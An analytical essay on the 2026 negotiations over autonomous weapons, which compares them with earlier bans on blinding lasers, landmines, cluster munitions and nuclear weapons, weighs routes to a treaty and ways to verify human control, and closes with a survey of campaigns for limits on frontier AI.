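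Governments agreed to affirm human control but not to mention ethics. According to Human Rights Watch, the report that the GGE adopted in September 2026 affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026) reports that Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, called this affirmation the decisive point. But the group cut the draft's reference to ethical considerations. It also narrowed the scope from international law to IHL alone, which removed human rights law, which Rosert and Sauer considered the branch most relevant to dignity. They had already conceded in 2019 that dignity carries little weight in a forum concerned with IHL.

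The references to human control may commit governments to less than they seem to. In a statement on the September report, recorded in the United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Few campaigners ask for constant control, but a government that reads the text as Turkey does has accepted the wording without taking on any new duty.

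### Banning a weapon before it does harm

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers shows that governments sometimes act before a weapon has victims. Sweden and Switzerland took up the idea in 1986. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991, where doctors and others explained what it would mean to blind soldiers permanently. There was no mass campaign. The United States at first opposed a ban, then adopted its own policy against using such weapons and supported a treaty. The CCW parties agreed on a protocol in October 1995, under the same consensus requirement that has delayed rules on autonomous weapons.

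The protocol prohibits only lasers designed to blind, as Britain and the United States wanted. France and Germany had wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding by any means. Armies may still use lasers to aim weapons or measure distances, even if someone loses their sight as a side effect.

Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic presented this protocol as a model for autonomous weapons in *Precedent for Preemption* (2015). Rebecca Crootof, an American legal scholar, replied within weeks in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015). She agreed that the laser ban had been a great success, because no state had ever used the weapon in armed conflict. But she thought it had succeeded for reasons that do not apply to autonomous weapons.

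Crootof combined her own study of past bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and identified twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Several concern how much armies would lose, which is less if the weapon is ineffective, if they have another way of doing the same job, or if they have not yet adopted it. Others concern how the weapon harms people, whether the ban has a clear and narrow scope, and whether anyone can detect violations. In her judgment, only one of the twelve, an active civil society, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons.

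Most of the conditions favoured a ban on permanently blinding lasers. Governments knew what they were giving up, and they lost little because a soldier can often achieve the same purpose with a dazzler, a laser that blinds temporarily. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, can go where no person would survive and react faster than any person can, which in Crootof's view makes them uniquely effective.

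Human Rights Watch acknowledged that autonomous weapons, unlike blinding lasers, could revolutionize warfare, but argued that this made an early ban more urgent. Crootof answered that this potential also makes governments less willing to agree to a ban. Both claims can be true, because Human Rights Watch was explaining why a ban would be valuable and Crootof was estimating whether states would accept one.

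Her conditions are not strict requirements. In the mid-1990s, almost every army in the world had anti-personnel mines, and most defence ministries insisted they needed them. By her list, both facts should have made a ban difficult, yet more than 160 states joined the Mine Ban Treaty. Landmines did meet other conditions on the list very well. They were indiscriminate and notorious, and everybody could understand what the ban covered.

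Crootof's assessment also needs updating, because conditions for a ban have become both better and worse. State commitment is much stronger than in 2015. More than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the November 2026 conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by Anews. But a ban would no longer be clearly pre-emptive. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2015 that fully autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Activists quoted in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have since appeared in some conflicts, though not on a large scale.

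Crootof recommended a framework convention with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation, because states may regulate a weapon that they refuse to ban, as they did with nuclear weapons. The campaign has moved some way towards her position. It now asks for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and for restrictions on the others.

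### Did armies need mines and cluster munitions?

Crootof's argument depends heavily on military value, and armies have overestimated the value of a weapon before. In January 1994, national military experts at an ICRC meeting on landmines agreed unanimously that the mine was a legitimate weapon with no viable alternative. Governments said much the same at the 1995 CCW review conference, usually without offering evidence.

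The ICRC, which had called for a total ban in February 1994, commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the UN on mine clearance. The ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines Friend or Foe?* (1996) considers 26 conflicts since 1940 and finds none in which anti-personnel mines played a major role in the outcome. This is a demanding test because few weapons decide a war by themselves.

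The tactical findings are more damaging to the case for mines. A border minefield works only if soldiers watch it continuously and can fire on anyone who enters, and even then such minefields failed to prevent infiltration. Infantry advanced straight through minefields and accepted the casualties. A South African specialist estimated that someone crossing a traditional minefield, with three anti-personnel mines per metre of front, had about a 10 per cent chance of stepping on one. Mines also killed and injured soldiers on the side that laid them and restricted that side's movements.

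Officers from eight countries met and unanimously adopted the study's conclusions. By August 1997, 55 serving and retired officers from 19 countries had endorsed them, including Peter de la Billière, who had commanded British forces in the Gulf War. The list is less representative than its length suggests, because 12 of the 55 were Peruvian and none came from the United States, Russia or China. The ICRC had also settled its position on a ban before the study, and it used only open sources. But it knew of no other public study of the question, so the armies that called mines indispensable had apparently never checked whether they were.

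In 2004 ten officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study for the ICRC and reaffirmed it, concluding that no circumstances justified using anti-personnel mines. Ukraine has since resumed using them, so the officers' conclusion did not hold in the kind of war it was meant to cover.

Blagden's study also examined substitutes for mines and proposed connecting electronic sensors to machine guns or other direct-fire weapons, which would catch nearly every infiltrator instead of one in ten. If a person confirmed the threat and decided to fire, the study argued, such a system would be more effective than a minefield and cause far fewer indiscriminate casualties. Without that person, it would be an autonomous weapon aimed at people, which makes the proposal awkward for today's campaign. Armies could give up mines partly because sensors and remote weapons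 were improving. It is harder to name an equally attractive replacement for autonomy, because autonomy is itself among the replacements for older weapons.

### The promise of a better bomblet

Governments that wanted to keep mines and cluster munitions promised that technology would make these weapons safe. In a study, Blagden rejected this claim for mines, arguing that self-destruct devices might fail, that armies could re-lay the same field repeatedly in a long war, and that a mine that had switched itself off would still frighten people away from their land. Neither side had much field data to support its position.

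Better data existed for the M85, the self-destructing submunition that Britain wanted to exempt from the cluster munition treaty. Its manufacturer and several governments claimed that fewer than 1 per cent failed to explode. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), the report presented at the Vienna conference, examined sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had used it in 2006. At the three sites with enough data for firm conclusions, 9.6, 11.5 and 12.2 per cent had failed. The report excluded cases in which a whole container had failed to open properly, so the true rates were probably higher.

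The reasons for the failures matter more than the exact rate. An M85 bomblet arms itself by spinning after the shell releases it, and the rate of spin depends on how powerful a charge the gunners used. The force on the bomblet's parts also depends on where it sat in the shell and which way it faced. Too much spin could break the bomblet. Some bomblets collided in the air or were damaged on ejection, which could disable the main fuze and the self-destruct mechanism together. The tests had missed much of this because they were done on hard ground, where the main fuze nearly always worked and the self-destruct mechanism was rarely needed.

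The Norwegian government paid for the study while it was leading the Oslo Process, and Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid, a charity that wanted a broad ban. The study still reported evidence that helped opponents of a broad ban. The M85 failed significantly less often than American submunitions without self-destruct mechanisms, although King and colleagues could not say how much of the difference was due to the mechanism. By then Norway and Austria had suspended use of their own M85 stocks, so they were asking other governments to take a step they had already taken.

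Even a bomblet as reliable as its maker claimed would have left a serious problem, because armies fire so many of them. British forces fired roughly 100,000 M85 bomblets around Basra, Iraq, in 2003. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* (2025), which accompanied a new edition of the M85 study after Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty, calculates that a 1 per cent failure rate for all the submunitions used in Lebanon in 2006 would have left about 40,000 duds. The charity calculates that the same rate would have left 1,000 duds around Basra.

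Two lessons from the M85 probably apply to autonomous weapons. Tests can leave out the conditions that cause failures in battle, such as mud, smoke, unusual clothing or an enemy trying to fool the sensor. And a low error rate can still mean many dead civilians if the weapons are cheap and an army launches them by the thousand.

But autonomous weapons may not fail in the same way as the M85. It was a small mechanical device, and King and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a similar one much more reliable, whereas an army can retrain software after every mission. Still, the M85 evidence gives governments a good reason to demand field data before they accept claims about accuracy. The GGE's report does not help them much because, according to Human Rights Watch, its negotiators removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

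### What autonomy adds in Ukraine

Much of what people call autonomous warfare in Ukraine is remote control. A pilot watches a video feed, chooses a target and steers a small drone into it. These drones are cheap and deadly, but their success doesn't show that autonomy has military value. That depends on what an army gains when software makes the decision instead of the pilot.

In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Alexander Blanchard of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute lists the main attractions of autonomous weapons. A weapon without an operator does not in theory need a constant communication link, so it can work where the enemy jams radio signals. An army short of soldiers may need fewer people at the front with such weapons, and if they are cheap, it can also afford to lose them.

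Small drones are cheap whether or not they are autonomous. The other two advantages, resisting jamming and needing fewer pilots, come more directly from autonomy, but each has limits. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that a pilot controls through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. However, the cable restricts the drone's range, and every drone still needs its own pilot. A shortage of pilots is therefore a better argument for autonomy than jamming, since one person could launch many weapons that find their own targets.

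Jamming has also encouraged designs that are only partly autonomous. In one common arrangement, the pilot marks a target and the drone steers itself over the last stretch, even if it loses the signal. Under the GGE's September description, this system would not count as a lethal autonomous weapon as long as a person chose the specific target and the timing. So an army can get some protection against jamming without using the weapons that campaigners most want to ban.

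Reports conflict on how often armies use autonomous weapons. Blanchard writes that these weapons cause casualties every day in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In an Associated Press report carried by WFTV, activists describe deployment in "select instances", and WUWM says that people remain in control for now. Blanchard may be including drones that steer themselves to a target a pilot chose, while the other two reports include only drones that select their own targets.

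It would be harder to measure how often autonomous weapons fail than it was for King and colleagues to measure the failure rate of the M85 submunition. Duds lie on the ground until someone finds them, so investigators could compare their number with the number fired. After a drone hits the wrong vehicle, the wreckage may not show whether a pilot or a program caused the mistake. Investigators would need records from armies and manufacturers, which have little reason to publish bad results.

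Without such records, outsiders cannot say with much confidence how well autonomous attack works or whether it is worth more than remote control. The officers of 1994 were also sure that mines were indispensable. The case for autonomy is more plausible than theirs because autonomy addresses specific problems that armies have today. Armies also have a competitive reason to adopt it. An army can clear or go around an enemy's mines without having any of its own, but if the enemy's drones keep flying after losing their radio link and its own do not, the natural response is to copy the enemy.

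Armed groups could copy the technology too. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told WUWM that some autonomous weapons are easy to buy or even build, including for criminals. She was arguing for rules, but a government that expects to face such weapons could just as easily see this as a reason to keep its own, although it might prefer to defend itself by other means.

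### Great powers, allies and their reasons

Great-power opposition can't by itself explain why autonomous weapons have no treaty, because the Ottawa treaty on mines and the Oslo treaty on cluster munitions were adopted despite the same opposition. The laser ban differed in that the United States came to support it.

The opponents give reasons similar to those of earlier decades. The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, as Reuters reported in September 2026, and the United States wanted flexibility even in the non-binding text, especially on human judgment. Both governments say that existing law is enough. The American argument that governments can revise a voluntary document more quickly has some force for rules about a particular technology, but less for a rule that a person must be able to understand and stop an attack, because that rule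 need not change whenever the software does.

Whether existing law is enough depends partly on accountability. According to the GGE chair's account in ThePrint, some states think new rules are needed because IHL places duties on states and individuals, not on machines. Opponents can reply that the commander remains responsible for every weapon the army uses. The ICRC agrees, and Hinds told WUWM that "the commander remains accountable". It is harder to say whether convicting a commander who could not have foreseen what the weapon would attack would be fair, or even possible. Existing law does not say how well a commander must understand a weapon before launching it, but a new treaty could.

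Israel had also signalled its reluctance before the November conference. Israel has an industrial interest in the outcome because it makes the Harpy, a loitering munition that Rosert and Sauer call probably the best example of an existing autonomous weapon. In a report carried by WFTV, the Associated Press attributes a similar motive to Russia and the United States, saying that the leading developers of AI weapons want fewer restrictions. Commercial and military interests would explain these countries' position even if nobody believed the legal arguments, but they do not show that the arguments are wrong.

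The clearest difference from the earlier processes is that Canada and Norway, the middle powers that led Ottawa and Oslo respectively, were not among the seven states that proposed a protocol in October 2026. Only one of the seven, Belgium, is a NATO member, but the Oslo core group also had only one, Norway. The 2026 sponsors are therefore not obviously a weaker group than the one that produced the cluster munition treaty.

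The governments that still need persuading have changed more. Britain, France, Germany and Japan came to the 2008 Dublin talks sceptical of a ban on cluster munitions and with weapons they wanted to protect, but they accepted a ban. Antena 3 lists all four as opponents of binding law on autonomous weapons. This looks like a change of direction for France and Germany. Germany's governing parties promised in 2013 and 2018 to work for a ban, and President Emmanuel Macron said in 2018 that a person should always make the final decision to fire.

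One explanation is that these governments now want autonomous weapons themselves. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them worry about a large war in Europe, and the same worry drove several of their allies out of the mine treaty. According to ThePrint, the GGE's chair mentioned European treaty withdrawals when describing the difficult setting for the talks. Autonomous drones would suit rich countries that are short of soldiers, such as Japan, South Korea and most of Europe.

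Their public reasons neither confirm this nor rule it out. Turkey, whose companies export armed drones widely, has been the most explicit. In the same statement to the United Nations talks, it said that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument or form the basis for one, and that any document should simply record where states agree. Turkey wants the talks to stay in the CCW and proceed by consensus, which would let it block a treaty there. Japan also wants consensus, but says that effective rules depend on it.

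Some governments avoid a treaty for reasons other than protecting a weapon. Blanchard and a colleague found that policymakers disagree about whether to seek comprehensive rules at once or build them up gradually. Some value even non-binding guidance because it might influence behaviour and help lead to binding law. A European government could hold this view sincerely, or adopt it because it requires no concessions and keeps the government's options open. Its diplomats would say the same things in either case.

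Norway is the best evidence that the former leaders have not simply come to oppose a treaty. Although it borders Russia and belongs to NATO, it asked in 2026 for a strong mandate to negotiate prohibitions. It has apparently decided to support a treaty without leading the effort. We can infer even less from Canada's absence from the list of sponsors, because a government can decline to sponsor a proposal for many reasons.

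States can agree to ban a weapon even if they want or own it. Norway and Austria owned M85 submunitions when they helped to start the campaign against them, and Britain gave up weapons that it had spent months defending. They did so after investigators had counted the duds in Lebanon and found that the failure rate was about ten times the manufacturer's figure. The seven sponsors of the 2026 proposal have no comparable field evidence to show officials in Berlin, Ankara or Tokyo, who can go on believing that autonomous weapons will be accurate enough and that their armies will need them.

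## What would a treaty made outside the CCW achieve?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons probably have enough votes to adopt one outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out, at least at first. The treaty's effect would therefore depend largely on countries such as Germany, Japan and South Korea, which can afford these weapons but reportedly resist binding law.

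### Four routes to a treaty

| Route | Procedure | Who can block it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone process | A government invites states that accept a stated goal, and they set their own rules | No single state; under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of participants | A host must lead for a year or more, and hesitant allies may stay away |
| General Assembly conference | A resolution convenes the talks and sets the dates | No single state; under a two-thirds rule, just over a third of those voting | Opponents can attend and vote, and campaigners may get less access |
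| Majority voting in the CCW | Parties stop treating consensus as necessary | Possibly one state, until the parties settle that they may vote | A long fight over procedure |
| Waiting for 2028 | The GGE recommends a legal form to the parties | Any party, in the GGE and again at the parties' meeting | Two more years, and perhaps five |

Paying for a standalone process is easier than finding a government that will commit its diplomats for the length of the talks and put up with complaints from its allies. CCW parties budgeted $348,700 for ten days of talks. At that rate, the 25 days that the seven sponsors wanted in 2027 would cost about $870,000. A host would also have to help poorer states attend, as Norway did through a sponsorship programme that the UN Development Programme helped to run.

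A General Assembly conference needs a resolution, and there seem to be enough votes to pass one. In October 2026, 163 states voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons and five voted against. A resolution to open treaty talks in New York would go further and so lose some of those votes. But even if 51 of the 163 states switched sides, it would pass by 112 to 56, exactly the two-thirds majority that the UN Charter requires for important questions.

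The drawback is that every UN member can take part, including those that want the talks to fail. Nuclear-armed states stayed away from the 2017 conference on nuclear weapons, so supporters of a ban had an easy majority. But opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons might attend. If all 193 members voted under a two-thirds rule, 65 of them could block the text. Human Rights Watch also objects that campaigners and the ICRC could not enter the closed meetings where states finished the nuclear treaty.

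Both routes would admit states outside the CCW, and some of those states care about being included. On the last day of the November 2026 conference, Egypt's delegation protested loudly against the exclusion of several non-parties from the negotiations, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian.

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to press for a majority vote inside the CCW instead, because consensus is a tradition in Geneva that the convention does not necessarily require. The military powers would then remain in the negotiations, and the result would be an ordinary protocol that Russia could decline to join.

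Getting to a vote would be difficult. In November 2026 the parties could not even adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, so a chair who called a vote would have had no agreed rule to cite. Russia and others would object. Turkey wants the talks to proceed by consensus, and Japan thinks effective rules depend on it. Other governments may favor a protocol on autonomous weapons but prefer to keep a veto over the next protocol, which might concern a weapon they value.

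Waiting for 2028 would require the least of everyone. According to Yeni Şafak, Julien Thöni, the president of the November conference, told reporters that the next two years would clarify which weapons IHL prohibits and which ones states could regulate. That work would help whichever forum later wrote a treaty. But the consensus rule would still apply, and Løvold notes that the CCW last adopted a protocol in 2003.

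Meanwhile, armies are getting used to these weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that many drones in the Russia-Ukraine war have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Løvold mentions reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Armies will be harder to persuade to give up a weapon after training with it for two more years. But two more years of war may also produce the field evidence that treaty supporters lack. Britain might well have kept the M85 if nobody had counted its duds in Lebanon.

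### The 2022 case for leaving

In 2022, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in detail for moving treaty talks out of the CCW. That March, Russia had used up two of the five days of a GGE session by refusing to adopt the agenda.

Human Rights Watch faults four features of the CCW. Its parties have no common purpose, because most want new law while a few are developing the weapons. They decide by consensus and had set no deadline. Campaigners' place in the talks was also uncertain, since Russia and India tried in July 2022 to stop them from commenting on a draft report. The treaties on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons came from talks that had a declared goal and a deadline and allowed decisions by vote. Campaigners took part in all three, though less fully in the nuclear talks.

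The common purpose probably matters most, but it has a drawback. A conference limited to states that already want a treaty will agree quickly because the states that disagree are absent, so its speed is little indication of whether the treaty will affect those states.

A 2022 Human Rights Watch report says the three treaties took between seven and 15 months from launch to adoption. The seven-month figure, for the nuclear treaty, is a little misleading because governments had already spent several years preparing for it through three international conferences and a UN working group. But a treaty on autonomous weapons has had even more preparation, so a short negotiation is plausible.

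The CCW has done slightly better since 2022 than the report predicted. The GGE has agreed on a text and must report by a fixed date, but nobody has promised to finish a treaty by then.

The 2022 report also answers governments that want a treaty but hesitate to negotiate one outside the CCW. Some had said privately that doing so would look like interference with the talks in Geneva. The report replies that the goal matters more than the forum. It also makes the legalistic but fair argument that the 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which implies that there can be others.

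In response to concerns about legitimacy, the report says that UN agencies took part in the Ottawa and Oslo Processes and that the secretary-general administers both treaties. It also compares memberships in 2022, when the CCW had 126 parties, its protocols had between 96 and 119, the Mine Ban Treaty had 164, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions had 110. More states had joined the mine treaty than the CCW or any of its protocols. The cluster munition treaty had about as many parties as a typical CCW protocol, a respectable number for a treaty that was only 14 years old. Legitimacy is the easiest of these concerns to answer, because a treaty binds the states that join it regardless of where they negotiated it.

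The absence of military powers is a more serious worry. Human Rights Watch replies that the Oslo Process included more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions and two thirds of those that had produced or used them. These fractions don't reflect the size of each country's arsenal, but they show that many participants had something to give up, which would matter just as much for autonomous weapons.

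Some governments also fear that a humanitarian process would neglect security. The report argues that a treaty could do more than IHL to prevent an arms race, because IHL mainly governs how armies use weapons, while a treaty could also cover development and production. This argument has become stronger since 2022, because the GGE's September 2026 text dropped its references to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. A CCW instrument based on that text might not cover them.

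### Are there enough supporters?

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW. Drawing on research about how new norms spread, they thought a successful campaign needed support from about a third of all states, including influential ones, and a state to lead it, as Canada had done for mines and Norway for cluster munitions. Only 30 of the CCW's parties supported a ban at the time, and Rosert and Sauer found neither the necessary support nor a state to lead the campaign.

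The number of supporters has grown a great deal since then, though the total depends on what one counts. By October 2026, Løvold reported, 130 countries had signalled support for a new treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the November conference.

| States | What they had done |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for a resolution asking the CCW to negotiate an instrument |
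| 130 | Signalled support for a new treaty |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument by mid-conference in November |
| 76 | Supported moving to negotiations by September, 70 of them as CCW parties |
| About 12 | Backed a one-year deadline |
| 7 | Sponsored the proposal for a protocol |

In September 2026, 76 states supported negotiations, more than the third of the world's states (about 65) that Rosert and Sauer had in mind. That is also three times the support Norway could count on when it issued its invitation to the Oslo Process, after 25 states backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions in November 2006. Three months after that declaration, 46 states endorsed the Oslo Declaration, and in May 2008, 107 adopted the treaty.

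But we shouldn't expect the same growth. The number of supporting states more than quadrupled between the Swedish declaration and Dublin, and there aren't enough countries in the world for that to happen starting from 76. Many governments joined the Oslo Process because somebody had finally asked them to take a position, but after 13 years of talks on autonomous weapons, most governments that favour a treaty have probably already said so.

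In September, 70 CCW parties backed negotiations, 16 short of two thirds. The 98 states counted in November may have closed that gap. If no more than 12 of them were outside the CCW, the rest would provide the 86 votes needed.

Leadership has improved less than the numbers. In 2020 Rosert and Sauer observed that active governments in the Global South had failed to form a coalition with Western ones. The seven sponsors of 2026, three Latin American and four Western, are such a coalition, but they have not invited others to a treaty conference. A European diplomat quoted by RBC-Ukraine said that the political will to regulate these weapons did not match the urgency of the issue.

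### Why a vote for a resolution is not a promise to join

The 163 votes for the resolution are the largest number supporters can cite, but the least useful for predicting which states would join a treaty. The resolution asked the CCW to negotiate and did not restrict any state's weapons. A foreign ministry can usually support such a text by itself. To join a treaty, a government also has to persuade its defence ministry to give something up, and often needs parliament's approval.

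Polls have a similar weakness. Løvold reports that in a survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue, 94 per cent of respondents in Britain wanted a treaty to limit how armies use AI weapons. Yet the British government reportedly prefers a non-binding accord. Public opinion may still become useful once there is a text to sign, as it did in Britain in 2008, when ministers had days to decide on a particular treaty.

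The nuclear ban shows how much support a treaty can lose between a vote and ratification. According to Human Rights Watch, 138 states voted in 2015 to set up a working group on nuclear disarmament, and 123 voted in 2016 to open negotiations on a ban. In 2017, 122 of the 124 states taking part in the final vote supported the treaty. By October 2022, 68 states had joined and another 26 had signed without joining. At least 54 of the 122 supporters, or 44 per cent, had therefore not joined five years after voting for the treaty.

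If the 98 states that supported a binding instrument in November 2026 joined at the same rate, a treaty on autonomous weapons would have about 55 parties after five years. A better outcome seems possible, since 121 states signed the mine treaty when it opened in December 1997 and it eventually gained more than 160 parties. But its supporters were campaigning against a weapon that was easy to understand and had a very large number of victims.

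### The nuclear ban and its absent possessors

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is the clearest case of a ban negotiated without any state that had the weapon. Its supporters had grown frustrated with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose review conferences decide by consensus. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, and 127 states endorsed a pledge to work for new law. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the negotiations, which took one week in March 2017 and three in June and July.

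The Netherlands challenged the final text, which forced a vote. It was the only state to vote against, and one other abstained. Under consensus, the Dutch objection could have blocked the treaty, but the voting rule allowed the treaty to be adopted anyway. At Oslo in 1997 and Dublin in 2008, the voting rule had been only a threat.

People still disagree about what the treaty has achieved. Human Rights Watch argues that it has strengthened legal and political norms against nuclear weapons and begun to set new standards for helping victims. The treaty also requires parties to clean up land contaminated by nuclear use or testing, which they can do without help from any nuclear power. But the Human Rights Watch report gives no example of a nuclear-armed state that changed its weapons or plans because of the treaty. Human Rights Watch also counts the absence of those states from the negotiations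 as an advantage, because nobody was there to oppose strict provisions. Their absence did make the text stronger, but the treaty does not remove any warheads because it binds no state that has them.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could achieve more than the nuclear ban, even if the same great powers stayed out. Most parties to the nuclear ban had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so the ban changed little in practice. No equivalent promise exists for autonomous weapons, which are also far cheaper and easier to build. A middle-income country that joined a treaty in 2028 might give up weapons its army would otherwise have bought in 2032.

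Some parties would also have to change how they use weapons they already own. A warship's defensive gun can fire on its own, and a treaty that regulated such systems would require a person to watch them. The most useful treaty might therefore be less complete than the nuclear ban, prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and setting workable rules for the rest.

### What could it change for states outside?

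A promise not to export banned weapons would do little to limit supply at first, because Turkey, which exports armed drones, and Israel, which makes the Harpy, are unlikely to join early. The treaty might have more effect on demand. If a hundred states promised not to acquire autonomous weapons that target people, manufacturers would have a reason to offer a version that needs a person's approval for each attack.

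Rules for manufacturers would be less effective against armed groups, which can build their own weapons. The UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons aimed at people could become increasingly accessible to such groups and to criminals unless states prohibited them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). A prohibition could keep some factory-made systems from reaching them through arms dealers in member states. It could do little about home-made drones, because cameras, small motors and image-recognition software all have ordinary civilian uses.

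Investment rules could affect companies in countries that never join. The cluster munition treaty bans assisting others with prohibited acts. If a treaty on autonomous weapons did the same, a party could forbid its banks and pension funds from financing the production of banned weapons. This would work best against a specialist manufacturer that needs foreign capital. It would be much harder to apply to a firm that sells the same recognition software to armies and to farmers for monitoring fields from the air. A large arms company with a government contract might be little affected if a few Austrian or Irish investors withdrew.

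Rules on military cooperation would be difficult to settle. In 2008 the allies of the United States obtained a clause that let them operate alongside forces using cluster munitions, and they would want a similar one in a treaty on autonomous weapons. The problem is larger for these weapons because their use is harder to foresee. An officer in a joint headquarters can usually find out whether an ally plans to fire cluster munitions, but an officer who adds an enemy radar to a shared database may not know whether a pilot or an autonomous weapon will attack it. Mother Jones reports that American forces already use AI-powered weapons in the war against Iran, so allies could face this problem soon.

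A strict ban on assistance would probably keep most NATO members out, while a loose one would let a party help plan attacks that it could not legally carry out itself. Drafters who wanted Britain, Germany and Japan to join would probably choose the loose version, as O'Ceallaigh did in Dublin. They could still oblige parties to discourage allies from using the weapons, which would at least give a party a reason to object before an operation begins.

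Much of the treaty's remaining influence on non-parties would have to come from stigma, which depends on journalists and investigators being able to say that a particular army used a banned weapon. A landmine in the ground is fairly strong evidence of this, but it is much harder to prove that nobody had proper control over a drone.

### How could anyone check human control?

Parties to the Ottawa and Oslo treaties report to the UN secretary-general and can ask each other for clarification through his office when they suspect a violation. Independent researchers also monitor use, production and transfers. Neither treaty depends on surprise inspections. A treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this system, but reports and field research would reveal less, because human control depends on what an operator knew and could do at the time of an attack.

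Compliance would depend partly on the weapon's design. Inspectors could check whether it has a working abort command, whether its target profiles include people, and whether it can fire without a fresh signal from an operator. The last check would be the most convincing if the signal requirement were built into the hardware, because a software update could not then remove it. But such a weapon would stop working when the enemy jammed the signal, and resistance to jamming is a main reason armies want autonomy, so the rule that is easiest for outsiders to check would also reduce the weapon's military usefulness the most.

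Investigators would learn more from records of attacks. A weapon could log who activated it, which targets it was allowed to attack, how large an area it could search and for how long, and whether anyone could have stopped it. Investigators could compare the log with a treaty's numerical limits on area, duration and number of engagements, such as a limit of 10 square kilometres searched for half an hour. The phrase "meaningful human control" doesn't set a measurable limit, so a treaty that used it would need specific limits as well.

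Armies would hold these logs and would consider many of them secret. Digital signatures could make later changes detectable, but an army could still withhold a log by claiming to have lost it. Parties might agree to show logs to a small group of inspectors after a disputed attack. That would still be a lot to ask of a government at war, since the logs could help the enemy work out how the government's weapons find targets.

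An accurate record that a person approved a strike can also mislead. During the September talks, American and Russian delegates removed a requirement that a person check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine. A treaty made outside the CCW could restore that requirement, and investigators could look for a named person's approval beside each target. But Mother Jones reports that the Israeli military used AI to detect hundreds of thousands of targets between October 2023 and the end of 2025. Even 200,000 targets would average about 245 a day. Approvals would prove little unless the log also recorded how long the person had looked at each target, what information they had, and how often they had rejected targets.

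## Have advocates of limits on frontier AI tried anything similar?

Advocates of limits on frontier AI have collected signatures, drafted treaties and, since September 2026, won the support of more than 30 political leaders for some form of international oversight. But no government has yet invited others to negotiate a treaty. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in the CCW when campaigners sought a treaty on them, whereas advocates of frontier limits still have to persuade governments to start talks.

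### What campaigners and developers have asked for

The campaign most like those on mines and cluster munitions is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025. It urges governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed the call, including former heads of state and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

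This deadline gave governments about 15 months, roughly as long as the Ottawa and Oslo Processes each took. But Canada offered to host the signing when it set its deadline in 1996, and campaigners cannot make that kind of offer.

The organizers also left open what governments should prohibit. Their examples include AI systems that copy themselves without human authorization, systems that nobody can shut down immediately, social scoring, autonomous weapons and AI-generated images of child abuse. They endorse none of these in particular and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. The Oslo Declaration was vague too, but it concerned one kind of weapon. A government could support the call for red lines because it wants to ban AI-generated images of child abuse, and have no intention of restricting how companies train their models.

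The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, also from 2025, is much more specific about what to ban. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement says the ban should last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures. It sets no deadline and does not name the governments or the body that should impose the ban.

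The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported that critics, including the policy analyst Dean Ball, complained that the statement did not explain how to carry out a moratorium. The blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. People did work out the details after the Oslo Declaration, but its signatories were governments that had promised to finish a treaty.

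The third appeal came from the industry. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison counted 1,324 and lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories.

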